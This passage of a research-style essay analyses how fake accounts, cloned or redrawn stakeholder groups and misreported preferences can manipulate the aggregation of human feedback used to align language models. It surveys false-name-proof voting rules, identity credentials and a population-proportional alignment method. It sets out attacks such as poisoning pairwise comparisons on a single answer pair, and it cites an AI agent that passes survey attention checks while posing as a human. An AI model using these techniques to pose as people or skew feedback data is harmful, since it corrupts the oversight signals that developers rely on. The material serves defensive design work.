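When a stakeholder group with a reward of 0.8 registers four times, each registration has the full reward of 0.8, not a 0.2 share. If another group has 0.2, the listed rewards add up to 1.0 before the cloning and 3.4 after it, so cloning can change a measure that depends only on the total. The proof that uses rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 also fails, because exact copies can't have different rewards.

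The conflict with the transfer principle survives, but it needs a different example. For an objective, the principle says that the score must rise when reward moves from a better-off group to a worse-off one. Call an unweighted objective clone-proof if its score stays the same when a group registers again with the same reward. Consider two lists of five registrations:

- 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8
- 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8

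Moving 0.3 from a group at 0.8 to a group at 0.2 turns the upper list into the lower one, so the transfer principle requires the lower list to score higher. But both lists could come from three groups at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with some groups registered more than once. A clone-proof objective must therefore give both lists the same score as those three groups.

Cousins notes that power means with p between minus infinity and 1 strictly reward equalising redistribution, except around zero, while the two endpoints reward it at least weakly. With equal weights, all the intermediate objectives must therefore be open to cloning, so the gains in the earlier table are not specific to the medical example.

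The theorem that only totals or constants remain does not hold for cloning, since the minimum reward is clone-proof and isn't constant. But few other options remain if a score never falls when a group's reward rises, because only the lowest and highest rewards can then affect it. Suppose three groups have rewards a, b and c, with b between the other two. Lowering b to a gives a clone of the list (a, c), and so does raising b to c, so the score is the same in both cases. Since the score can't fall as b rises from a to c, b has no effect on it.

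If the score also never falls under an equalising transfer, it depends only on a, the reward of the worst-off group. Registering that group twice gives (a, a, c), where c is the highest reward. We can then move half of the gap between a and c from the top group to one of the two at a, which lowers the highest reward to halfway between a and c. The score can't have fallen, because the transfer was equalising, and it can't have risen, because a lower maximum is never better. Repeating this brings the maximum as close to a as we like, so by continuity the score is the same as if every group received a.

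For divided wealth, the minimum fails badly. It drops from 10 to 1 in the example where someone moves 1 into a new account.

### Dividing the weight instead

The argument assumes that the developer has only a list of rewards. If the objective also has weights, a group's registrations can split its weight, much as a person's accounts split that person's wealth.

The geometric mean satisfies both requirements when the weights are divided. If the upper list comes from three groups, the two registrations at 0.2 share one third of the weight, as do the two at 0.8, and the score is 0.431. The lower list also scores 0.431 if it comes from the same three groups. If each list comes from five separate groups, each registration has a weight of one fifth. The upper list then scores 0.418 and the lower list 0.457, so the transfer raises the score, as it should.

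This works because the developer knows which registrations belong together. In the wealth model, the equivalent is knowing the hidden table R, which would let an auditor add up each person's accounts and calculate an ordinary Gini coefficient. Dividing weight doesn't refute the impossibility, because it uses information that the theorem assumes is missing. The conflict returns if the weights are calculated from the rewards alone, like the similarity weights for the 60 accounts.

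### Redrawing groups brings back the original theorem

Splitting a group unevenly is much more like dividing wealth between accounts than cloning a group is. Suppose the people are fixed, and the developer knows each group's size and scores it by its average reward. A group of ten with an average reward of 0.5 can register as two groups of five, with averages of either 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5. Its total reward is 5 either way, just as total wealth stayed the same in the proof about one owner with two accounts.

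The original argument then applies almost unchanged. Any list of groups could come from splitting one group that contains everybody, so a score that does not depend on how organisers draw the groups can depend only on the average reward per person and the number of people. Among the power means, only the arithmetic mean with population weights meets this condition, and it has no inequality aversion.

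A score that depends only on the average reward is useless if it must also stay the same when fake accounts are added. Suppose two people have rewards of 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. One fake account that copies the person with reward 1 raises the average to 0.67, and more copies of either person can produce any fraction between 0 and 1. The score would have to be the same for all of these averages.

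| What someone can do | What a score that ignores it can depend on |
|---|---|
| Divide a fixed amount of wealth among accounts | The total wealth |
| Register exact copies of a group | The lowest reward |
| Redraw groups among a fixed set of people | The average reward and the number of people |
| Both copy accounts and redraw groups | Nothing, so the score is constant |

The second row assumes, as above, that the score never falls when a reward rises or when a transfer reduces inequality. The rows also assume that someone can use a move without limit and that the score must not change at all.

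Yaish and colleagues suggest relaxing these assumptions, for example by requiring robustness to only a limited number of Sybils or by accepting approximate guarantees. The earlier cloning table already gives a guarantee of the first kind. If no group can register more than twice and p = −1, the caveat group's reward can't rise above 0.59. But this bound holds only if the assumed limit on registrations does, and Yaish and colleagues warn that the quantities needed for such guarantees have proved hard to estimate in empirical studies.

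## Voting rules and identity checks against multiple accounts

A limit on how often a group can register helps only if it is enforced. A voting rule that made extra accounts useless would need no enforcement, but voting theorists have found that such rules can respond only slightly to how many people support each option.

### How repeated votes move an average

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) calls a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from taking part under several identities. The usual formal definition also requires that nobody benefit from reporting false preferences, so a false-name-proof rule is strategyproof.

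Average ratings are an easy target. Suppose ten people have rated an assistant's answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average is 8. Somebody who wants it lower opens k accounts and gives a 1 from each. The average becomes (80 + k)/(10 + k), which is 7.4 after one extra rating, 3 after 25 and 1.7 after 90. In general, moving an average m of n ratings to a target t with repeated ratings of v takes

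$$k=\frac{n(m-t)}{t-v}$$

accounts, so almost any value between m and v is within reach. A median is no safer. Eleven ratings of 1 outnumber the ten genuine ones, and the median becomes 1 whatever the ten people thought.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, distinguish two versions of false-name-proofness. The basic version rules out only gains from casting the same vote repeatedly, as someone might by refreshing a web page. Strong false-name-proofness also rules out gains from casting different votes under different names. The difference matters for rules that ignore exact copies, because an attacker can vary the copies slightly.

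### How little a vote count can matter

In a majority vote between two options, A and B, one supporter of A who faces two supporters of B can add two accounts and win by three votes to two. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a unanimity rule that removes the incentive to add accounts. If all votes are for the same option, that option wins, and otherwise a fair coin toss decides. A lone supporter of A who faces supporters of B forces the coin toss with one vote, and extra votes change nothing. If both options already have votes, no further vote has any effect.

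The drawback is that A wins only half the time even with 100 supporters against one for B. No rule can do better when both options have supporters. To see why, let f(a, b) be the probability that A wins with a votes for A and b for B.

1. If a supporter of A never gains from a duplicate vote, then f(a + 1, b) ≤ f(a, b) whenever a is at least 1.
2. If nobody does better by staying at home, a condition called participation, then f(a + 1, b) ≥ f(a, b).
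3. Together these make f the same for every a from 1 upwards. The same reasoning applies to b, so f has a single value whenever both options have at least one vote.
4. If the rule treats the two options alike, that value must be 1/2.

The table compares three rules by the probability that A wins.

| Votes for A and B | Majority rule | One randomly drawn vote decides | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
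| 101 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 to 1 | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 60 to 40 | 100% | 60% | 50% |

Drawing one vote at random is strategyproof, since nobody gains by naming an option they like less, but it isn't false-name-proof, because extra accounts raise a person's chance of being drawn. In the medical example, the Nash product with one party per account gives the same shares as this lottery, so a side with 60 of the 100 accounts gets 60% of the answers. The max-min objective gives each side half of the answers however many accounts it has, as the unanimity rule does.

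The results are worse with more than two options. In 2008 Conitzer characterised the randomised rules that are strongly false-name-proof, satisfy participation, and treat all voters and all options alike. Conitzer calls a rule anonymity-proof if it meets the conditions on voters. The most responsive of these rules draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. Every other rule in the class ignores the votes with some fixed probability.

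If everyone has the same favourite among m options, it wins only if it is in the randomly drawn pair, which happens with probability 2/m. With ten candidate answers, that is a fifth of the time. A max-min objective with accurate rewards would choose the favourite every time, but people can manipulate that objective by exaggerating their preferences, which Conitzer's rules also have to prevent.

Conitzer and Yokoo saw little hope in restricting what people may prefer, since the difficulty already arises with two options. But restrictions help when the options lie on a line and each person prefers options closer to their favourite. Bonifacio and Fioravanti credit Todo and colleagues with characterising the strongly false-name-proof rules for such preferences in 2011.

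One rule that works against multiple accounts sets a default share of caveats, say 50%. If some people want less than the default and others want more, the default stands. If everyone wants more, the rule picks the smallest share requested, and if everyone wants less, the largest. Suppose three people want 70%, 80% and 90%. The result is 70%, and two hundred extra accounts asking for 95% would not change it, because only the lowest request matters. However, the outcome moves from the default only when everyone wants to move it in the same direction, so a single real person who wants 10% returns it to 50%, even if a thousand others want at least 70%.

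### Voting on a list of principles

When a public consultation writes a constitution for a model, people choose a set of principles rather than one option. Suppose their preferences are separable, meaning that whether a person wants a principle does not depend on which others are on the list. Fioravanti and Massó showed in 2024 that only two rules are then strategyproof and false-name-proof, can produce any list, and treat the principles alike. One rule includes a principle if at least one person votes for it, and the other includes it only if everyone does.

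Extra accounts add no power if a principle needs only one vote, or a unanimous vote, to get on the list. Under the one-vote rule, a single account can put every proposed principle on the list. Under the unanimity rule, a single account can keep the list empty by rejecting everything.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti asked what happens without separability. Their example comes from hiring: a committee member may want either of two professors but not both, because the two don't get along. Principles can clash in the same way, for instance if one asks for brief answers and another for complete explanations. The paper proves that no deterministic rule then meets the following five conditions together:

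- Every possible list can win.
- Only each person's favourite list counts.
- Nobody gains by repeating a vote.
- Nobody gains by staying away.
- The rule treats all principles alike.

The paper also proves that separable preferences are the largest domain on which every rule of this kind works. Adding one non-separable preference to the domain makes at least one of the rules fail.

One of the rules in their proofs counts each distinct ballot once and accepts a principle if more than half of the distinct ballots include it. Suppose 60 people submit identical ballots without the principle "add caveats", while 40 people submit ballots that all include it but otherwise differ from one another. The rule then counts 41 ballots, 40 of which include the principle, so it passes even though 60% of the people left it out. Similarity weights gave nearly the same result when 60 accounts agreed and 40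 didn't. The rule is also false-name-proof only in the weaker sense. With nine other principles to vote on, one person could submit 512 different ballots that all include "add caveats".

### When an extra vote costs something

These results all assume that a second identity is free. In 2008, Wagman and Conitzer studied voting rules in a setting where each vote has a cost. They found that, with two options, the most responsive rule picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

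A simple rule shows why a small cost per vote helps so much. Suppose each vote costs its owner 1% of what winning is worth to them, and A wins with probability 1/2 + 0.01 × (a − b), cut off at 0 and 1, where a and b are the numbers of votes for A and B. Each extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most one percentage point, so it is never worth more than it costs. A wins 70% of the time with 60 votes against 40, and always wins with 600 against 400.

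The calculation changes if supporters act together. When 60 supporters of A share the cost of one extra account, each of them gains a percentage point, so together they gain 60 times what the account cost. To remove this temptation, a rule may let an extra vote raise the chance of winning by at most 0.01/a, where a is the number of votes A already has. A hundred supporters against one can then win with a probability of at most

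$$\tfrac12+0.01\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{99}\right)\approx 0.55,$$

hardly better than with free identities. Wagman and Conitzer therefore also characterised rules that resist groups. Stakeholder groups, with a budget and an office, are more likely than individual voters to share costs in this way.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, treat the price of an identity as a variable. Ordinary mechanism design implicitly treats it as infinite, research on false-name-proofness mostly treats it as zero, and work on Sybil attacks often assumes that only one attacker can create identities cheaply. Their example is a Tullock contest, like the one between groups that pay for each registration. Participants split a reward of 10 in proportion to their identities, and each identity costs 0.1. Against three others with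 one identity each, a participant nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. The best choice is 14 identities, which nets 6.8. A second identity is unprofitable only if each one costs at least 1.5, or 15% of the reward.

Another proposal, called pie shrinking with crowding, reduces the reward as more identities appear. If identities are free and n of them get r(n) each, a second identity is useless only if 2r(n + 1) ≤ r(n), so every newcomer must at least halve everyone's share. If two participants get 5 each, four can get at most 1.25 each and ten about 0.02 each, so the rule removes the incentive to cheat by destroying most of the reward.

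The same trade-off applies to registering a stakeholder group twice. In the medical example, the caveat group gains 0.17 per member from a second registration at p = 0 and 0.09 at p = −1. A fee above those amounts would deter it, so the developer can charge less when inequality aversion is stronger.

But a flat fee has to deter groups of every size. For a group of 10,000 members, the gain from registering twice at p = 0 is worth about 1,700 units in total. A group of 20 can never get more than 20 units from any policy, so a fee that stops the large group from registering twice stops the small one from registering at all. Charging only for second registrations would solve this, but the developer would have to be able to identify them.

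On blockchains, participants can use smart contracts, which are programs that execute automatically, to bind several identities to a strategy in advance. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give examples of games in which extra identities become profitable only when participants can make such commitments.

### Splitting and merging votes under a quota

Under a power mean, splitting a group evenly is harmless if the parts share the original group's weight. Sharing the weight can fail to prevent manipulation if the groups vote and a proposal needs a fixed amount of weight to pass, as it might on a council that approves changes to an assistant's rules.

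Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) study weighted votes in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*. They write a game as a quota followed by the players' weights, so [5; 2, 2, 2] has three players with weight 2 and needs a total of at least 5 to win. They measure power in two ways. A player's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that their arrival brings the total up to the quota when players join a coalition one at a time in random order. The Banzhaf index is the number of coalitions in which a player's vote is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all players.

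Suppose that one of three players with weight 2 splits into two players with weight 1. The result depends on the quota.

| Quota | Power before the split | Shapley–Shubik power of both parts | Banzhaf power of both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, every player has a veto, so a player who splits in two ends up with two of the four vetoes. With a quota of 5, the two large players still have vetoes, but the small ones don't, because either can replace the other.

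Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two always less than doubles a player's Shapley–Shubik power and at most doubles their Banzhaf power. Losses can be much larger, since with n players the Shapley–Shubik index can fall by a factor of (n + 1)/2. Splitting into more parts is not always better. In the game [6; 5, 5], a player who splits in two raises their Shapley–Shubik power from 1/2 to 2/3, but one who splits into five parts ends up with 1/6. The two indices can also disagree. Splitting the large player in [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] lowers its Shapley–Shubik power from 0.40 to 0.33 but raises its Banzhaf power from 0.29 to 0.33.

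Mergers reverse splits, so they can also help or hurt. When everybody has a veto, merging always lowers the members' combined power, as in the joint-bargaining paradox. For example, if two of three players merge, their combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But in a vote with a quota of 5 and weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1, the two small players double their combined Shapley–Shubik power by merging.

Aziz and colleagues distinguish a voluntary merger from annexation, in which one player takes over another's weight and keeps all the power. Annexation never lowers the annexing player's Shapley–Shubik index, but it can lower the Banzhaf index. With a quota of 11 and weights of 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the largest player's Banzhaf index falls from 0.478 to 0.472 after it annexes a player with weight 1, because the remaining players together lose a smaller share of their decisive votes. Annexing a larger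 player can also give less power than annexing a smaller one. With a quota of 9 and weights of 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a player with weight 3 reaches a Banzhaf index of 0.400 by annexing the other player with weight 3, and 0.412 by annexing the one with weight 2.

Someone who wants to split therefore has to find out whether it would increase their voting power. Aziz and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for both indices, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but typical cases can still be easy. They tested random games with 5 to 24 players, average weights of 200 and a random quota, and tried every way of splitting one player's weight into two whole numbers. This simple search found a beneficial split in over 95.5% of the games for the Shapley–Shubik index and over 92.5% for the Banzhaf index.

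Most of the splits tested harmed the group that split, so a group that splits without calculating is likely to lose. But a group that can estimate the indices will usually find a split that benefits it. The quotas were random and may not resemble those of real councils, which more often require a simple majority or two thirds.

### Telling people from programs

Since false-name-proof rules pay so little attention to numbers, a developer who wants numbers to count has to limit accounts some other way. Conitzer and Yokoo reviewed the options in 2010:

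- **Official identity numbers** would work, but many people refuse to hand them over because they fear identity theft or prefer to stay anonymous.
- **CAPTCHAs**, puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers, stop a program from opening accounts in bulk but not a person from opening a few by hand.
- **Limits per internet address** have to be generous, because many people can share one address.
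- **Social networks** can expose clusters of fake accounts, since these have few links to genuine users.
- **Tests that a person can pass only once** would be ideal, but the early designs, based on memory, didn't work reliably.

Conitzer and Yokoo warn that stopping large numbers of accounts is often not enough, since a few can already bring a large benefit.

Language models have since weakened checks that rely on a task being hard for computers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers online surveys as a consistent persona, remembering its earlier answers and matching its writing to the persona's education. In 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents, it passed 99.8%. Westwood estimated that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents,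 at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

This shows what one agent could do, but not how many agents are already answering surveys. But developers who recruit annotators online depend on similar checks, and five cents per identity is close to zero, the price at which vote counts become useless. Checking by conversation is also unreliable. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

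Checking official documents or biometric data doesn't have this weakness. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing their identity. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and the services and the issuer can't link these pseudonyms, even if they cooperate. The pseudonym stays the same within a service, so the service can detect a second account opened with the same credential. This answers part of the privacy objection to identity numbers, though the issuer still has to examine each applicant, for example through official documents or biometric data.

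Such a credential limits the number of accounts per person, but not always to one. If a developer accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may hold three. Suppose that 40 people want caveats and 60 want plain answers, every account counts as one party, and only the caveat side uses all three issuers. At p = 0 the share of answers with caveats rises from 40% to 67%, and at p = −1 from 45% to 59%. People can also sell or lend their credentials.

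Accepting fewer issuers reduces this problem but excludes more people, since some have no documents or refuse biometric checks. Suppose a strict check excludes ten of the 40 people who want caveats and nobody on the other side. At p = 0, the share of answers with caveats falls from 40% to 33%. Adding twenty fake accounts that favor plain answers would have the same effect, so a developer should count wrongly excluded people as carefully as wrongly admitted accounts.

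### An identity gate tested on hospital records

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) compares an identity check with rules that judge participants only by what they submit. The comparison uses federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own patient records and sends only the changed parameters to a central server, which combines the updates. The server can't tell ten hospitals from one attacker with ten accounts.

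The experiment split 546,028 hospital admissions from one real dataset among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. After ten rounds, 2 to 15 fake participants joined. The paper measured the model by its AUC, the probability that it predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the undisturbed models scored between 0.87 and 0.89.

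The researchers compared plain averaging with several defences. One takes the median of each parameter across all updates. Another, FoolsGold, gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other. The identity gate accepts updates only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted body, such as a licensing board, and averages them. In some runs the fake participants all sent the same random update, and in others they trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

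| Defence | Identical fakes, a third of participants | Reversed outcomes, a third | Reversed outcomes, half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Median of each parameter | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Similarity discount (FoolsGold) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity gate, then averaging | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The median worked while fakes were a minority and failed when they made up half of the participants. The similarity discount, FoolsGold, worked in all three columns but failed when the fakes varied their updates to look less alike. The genuine hospitals were then more alike than the fakes, because they were learning from similar patients, so FoolsGold discounted them instead. When a third of the participants were fake, the fakes' share of the weight grew to 100% by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.46. Similarity weights had the same problem with the 60 sincere people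 who agreed, but here it occurred in a trained model.

The gate kept the AUC at about 0.87 when 60% of the participants were fakes, and it admitted none of the 15,785 updates that fakes submitted in training. Tertulino and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, because the gate doesn't check what an update contains. The gate depends on an honest issuer, since an issuer that certified fictitious hospitals would let fakes in.

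The gate also doesn't stop hospitals with valid credentials from sending harmful updates. When the largest hospital reversed its outcomes, the average AUC with the gate fell to 0.75, and one of the three runs ended at 0.48. With two such hospitals, the average was 0.41. Taking the median of the admitted updates kept the average at 0.89 in both cases, so the paper recommends combining the gate with a robust rule. The evidence comes from three to five runs per setting, with one or two dishonest hospitals that did not try to coordinate or misstate their size.

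The recommendation applies only partly to people's preferences. The hospitals were all predicting the same thing, so an update far from the others was probably wrong, whereas an annotator far from the others may want something different. In the earlier example with 100 people on one side and 300 on the other, the median gave the larger side everything. A developer can use the gate without the median, but then has no protection against verified people who misreport what they want.

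Hospitals are also unusually easy to verify because public authorities already license them, whereas there is no comparable public register of people who want caveats in medical answers. The prototype recorded credentials on a blockchain, which added about 1% to training time on a local test network. Running it would cost an estimated $28 per round of ten hospitals on the main Ethereum network, or $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Tertulino and colleagues say that ordinary digital certificates would exclude fake participants just as well at negligible cost. The blockchain adds a record that any member can inspect, which is useful if the hospitals don't trust whoever runs the server.

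### Verified people in redrawn groups

Even if a developer ensures that every account belongs to one real person, 40 verified people who want caveats can still form four associations of ten. Under equal group weights, they would gain as much as the caveat group did by registering four times.

Credentials help if the developer switches to population weights, because they make the membership figures reliable. The developer can also see whether the same 40 people have joined all four associations, and divide each person's weight among the associations they belong to.

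Group scores can still be manipulated, because they depend on who is grouped with whom. Suppose policy P gives nine verified people rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, while policy Q gives everyone 0.5. An organiser sorts them into three groups of three.

| How the organiser groups the nine people | Group averages under P | Max-min score of P | Harmonic mean of P (p = −1) | Winner |
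|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same reward together | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | Q |
| One person from each level in every group | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | P |

Equal group weights and population weights agree here because the groups are the same size. Identity checks can't distinguish the two rows, because the same nine people appear in both. Clustering software such as Polis's doesn't avoid the problem either, because a developer still has to choose how the software forms the groups.

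A credential could certify more than personhood. For example, one showing that someone holds a nursing licence would let the developer confirm that the members of a nurses' group are nurses. The developer would still have to decide whether to score all nurses as one group or score those who work night shifts separately.

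## Population-proportional alignment: limiting a group's influence to its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* groups people by the answer they rank first, so a developer doesn't have to decide whether nurses, for example, are one group or two. Its objective is meant to keep each group's share of answers close to its share of the population, even if the group's members misreport their preferences.

### A near-tie

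The paper starts with two groups that prefer different answers, one with just over half the population and the other with just under half. Standard RLHF fits a slightly higher reward to the larger group's answer, and a policy that maximises reward then gives that answer every time. Nash learning also gives the larger group's answer every time. If 1,000 people divide 501 to 499, three fake accounts on the smaller side reverse the outcome.

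The result is less extreme if the developer penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the shares are 51% and 49%, and the starting model gives both answers equally often. The fitted rewards differ by ln(51/49), or 0.04. The policy gives the larger side's answer 51% of the time at β = 1 and 69% at β = 20, where β again measures how hard the developer optimises. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves a general version of the β = 1 case. If the model picks between answers with the probabilities that the fitted rewards imply, everyone's average reward is the same as if the model copied a randomly drawn annotator's choice on each question. Pooled RLHF can therefore be close to proportional, but only if the developer does not optimise hard.

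### Two axioms

Let w be a group's share of the population and π the probability that the policy gives the group's favourite answer.

- **Population-proportional alignment:** π/w is at least α for every group. The number α must be above 0 and may depend on the population's preferences. At α = 1 every group gets exactly its share.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** if one group misreports its preferences, π is at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is above 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. Only a group that contains everybody can then get its answer every time.

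Standard RLHF violates both. Suppose 30% of people rank three answers in the order a, b, c, 45% rank them b, a, c, and 25% rank them c, a, b. RLHF ranks answers by Borda score, and the scores are 1.30 for a, 1.20 for b and 0.50 for c, so a always wins. If the 45% falsely claim to prefer c to a, the score of a drops to 0.85 and their first choice, b, always wins instead.

The lottery described earlier, in which one randomly drawn vote decides, is usually called random dictatorship, as in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022). It meets both axioms in their strongest form, since each group gets exactly its share of influence and can't raise it by lying.

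### Why comparisons don't reveal the shares

Random dictatorship requires knowing people's favourites, and pooled comparisons between pairs of answers don't contain that information. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves this with two populations.

| Population | Rankings | Random dictatorship gives a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| First | One third each: a, b, c; b, a, c; c, a, b | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second | Two thirds: a, b, c; one third: c, b, a | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

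In both populations, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each two thirds of the time. An algorithm given only these win rates must choose the same policy for both, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

The paper also proves that no such algorithm can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of answers. If every comparison ends in a tie, the safest policy gives all answers equally often, but half the people might rank one answer first while the other half rank it last. With ten answers, the first half would then get its favourite 10% of the time.

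### Building a policy from worst win rates

The comparisons still limit how large each group can be. Everyone whose favourite is answer k chooses it in every comparison, so the group's share can't exceed k's lowest win rate against any other answer:

$$w_k\le u_k=\min_{j\neq k}P(k\succ j).$$

The algorithm gives answer k with probability π(k), which is this upper limit u_k divided by the sum of all the limits. So every group gets at least 1/(u₁ + u₂ + …) of its share, and the developer can calculate this guarantee from the data.

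In the example with shares of 30%, 45% and 25%, the lowest win rates are 0.55 for answer a, 0.45 for b and 0.25 for c. They add up to 1.25, so the policy gives answer a 44% of the time, b 36% and c 20%. Every group gets at least 80% of its share. With only two answers, the limits equal the true shares, and the near-tie produces a nearly even split.

Some developers may want to favour the Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other one in a majority of comparisons. No rule can always pick the Condorcet winner and also satisfy the first axiom, because with shares of 60% and 40% the smaller group would get nothing. The paper therefore adds a softmax setting β, which is separate from the β in the near-tie example:

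$$\pi(k)=\frac{u_k\,e^{\beta u_k}}{\sum_j u_j\,e^{\beta u_j}}.$$

If two groups have shares of 60% and 40%, the larger group gets 60% of the answers at β = 0, 65% at β = 1 and 92% at β = 10. If the shares are 51% and 49%, the larger group gets 56% at β = 10, so the split is still fairly even. As β grows without limit, the policy always gives the answer with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

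### Tests on films and language models

The first test of the rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, with 100,000 comparisons drawn in each of 50 runs. The win rate is the chance that a random person prefers the policy's film to one picked uniformly at random. RLHF reached a win rate of 0.78 and Nash learning 0.77, but both had an α of 0, so at least one group got nothing. The proportional rule (β = 0) had a win rate of 0.60 and an α of 0.49. The limits u averaged 0.19 and so summed to about 3.8, which guarantees an α of only about 0.26, lower than the 0.49 measured.

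They also found that misreporting could raise the probability of a group's favourite film by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning and 0.0009 under the new rule at β = 1.

In the language-model tests, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One test used a question about favourite colour, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. The other two used 52,000 general prompts and two simulated groups of 80% and 20%, which disagreed about the level of expertise in one test and about whether the tone should be friendly in the other. The comparison method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each cell gives the win rate against the untrained model, then α.

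| Test | New rule, β = 0 | New rule, β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.62, 0.088 | 0.84, 0.0003 | 0.86, 0.0000 |
| Expertise | 0.76, 0.143 | 0.76, 0.127 | 0.77, 0.132 |
| Tone | 0.84, 0.501 | 0.85, 0.364 | 0.85, 0.379 |

In theory, α can be 1 in the last two tests, since they have only two kinds of answer. If the smaller group was the one that fell short of its share, it got about 3% of the answers in the expertise test instead of 20%, almost the same as under DPO. The researchers blame noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the answers, and describe the results as initial evidence. The evidence on manipulation comes from the film rankings, since the language-model tests didn't measure it.

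### What a group can gain by misreporting

A group does best by ranking its favourite first, truthfully, and lying about the rest to lower the other answers' win rates. But it can't push any other answer's u below the share of people who really rank that answer first, because those people always choose it. The other limits therefore add up to at least 1 − w, which gives

$$\pi\le\frac{u}{u+1-w}\le\frac{w+1}{2}.$$

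In the three-answer example, the 45% group can again falsely claim to prefer c to a. The limit for a then falls from 0.55 to 0.30, and b's probability rises from 36% to 45%, which is exactly the group's share. Under RLHF, the same lie won the group everything. The rule is not strategyproof, but it limits what a group can gain by lying.

For a group with a share of 0.2, the simple bound (w + 1)/2 is 0.6, three times its share. The tighter bound depends on u, which rises as more people outside the group prefer its favourite answer to the alternatives. If nobody else chooses that answer, u is 0.2 and the group can get at most 20%. If it wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, u is 0.5 and the bound is 38%. At u = 0.9, when nearly everyone prefers it to any single rival, the bound is 53%. So a small group can get far more than its share only if many people outside it also find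 its favourite answer acceptable.

### Splitting, fake accounts and mergers

Registering a group under several names has no effect because the algorithm doesn't take registrations as input. Splitting a group unevenly has no effect either, because the algorithm uses no group averages.

Fake accounts still benefit a group because they raise w. In the earlier example of 100 people against 300, adding 200 fake accounts to the smaller side has the same effect as under the Nash product with population weights. It also raises that side's bound on misreporting from 0.625 to 0.75. But proportionality makes the effect gradual, so three extra accounts can no longer reverse a near-tie.

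An attacker may not need extra accounts. The algorithm pools everyone's comparisons, so submitting more of them brings more weight. Because u is an answer's lowest win rate, an attacker can also lower it by targeting a single pair. With ten answers there are 45 pairs, so 10,000 comparisons give about 222 per pair. Suppose a rival answer has a lowest win rate of 0.60 and beats an unpopular answer in 200 of 222 comparisons. If an attacker submits 222 false votes on that pair, the rival wins only 200 of 444, and its u falls to 0.45. The manipulation theorem doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes that every group makes up the same share of the votes on each pair. Assigning pairs at random and capping the comparisons per account would prevent it.

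Groups with different favourites merge by agreeing to vote for a common one. Suppose A's 30% want a short list of caveats, M's 25% want a long list, and B's 45% want plain answers. A and M both prefer any caveats to none, and B's members are evenly divided between the two lists. The policy gives short lists 36% of the time, long lists 33% and plain answers 31%. If M's members agree to rank short lists first, the figures become 45%, 18% and 37%. A gains, but only if M's members knowingly vote against their own favourite. In the max-min example, by contrast, A could absorb M by registering a federation, possibly without M's members noticing.

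### Several versions of the same answer

In the merger example, 55% of the people wanted caveats, but before the merger the algorithm gave answers with caveats a total probability of 69%. This happened because it based each answer's probability on that answer's own worst win rate, and two of the three answers in the pool had caveats.

Near-copies make this worse. Suppose 40% of people want caveats, 60% want plain answers, and the pool contains k equally liked versions of the answer with caveats. Each version wins 40% of its comparisons with the plain answer and half of those with the other versions, so its u is 0.4 for any k. The share of answers with caveats is then 0.4k/(0.4k + 0.6).

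| Versions of the answer with caveats | Share of answers with caveats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 87% |

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* doesn't discuss copies, but these figures follow from its formula. The axioms still hold because each version counts as a separate answer with its own small group of supporters, and α falls as versions are added. This can happen without deliberate manipulation, since such pools usually contain many paraphrases.

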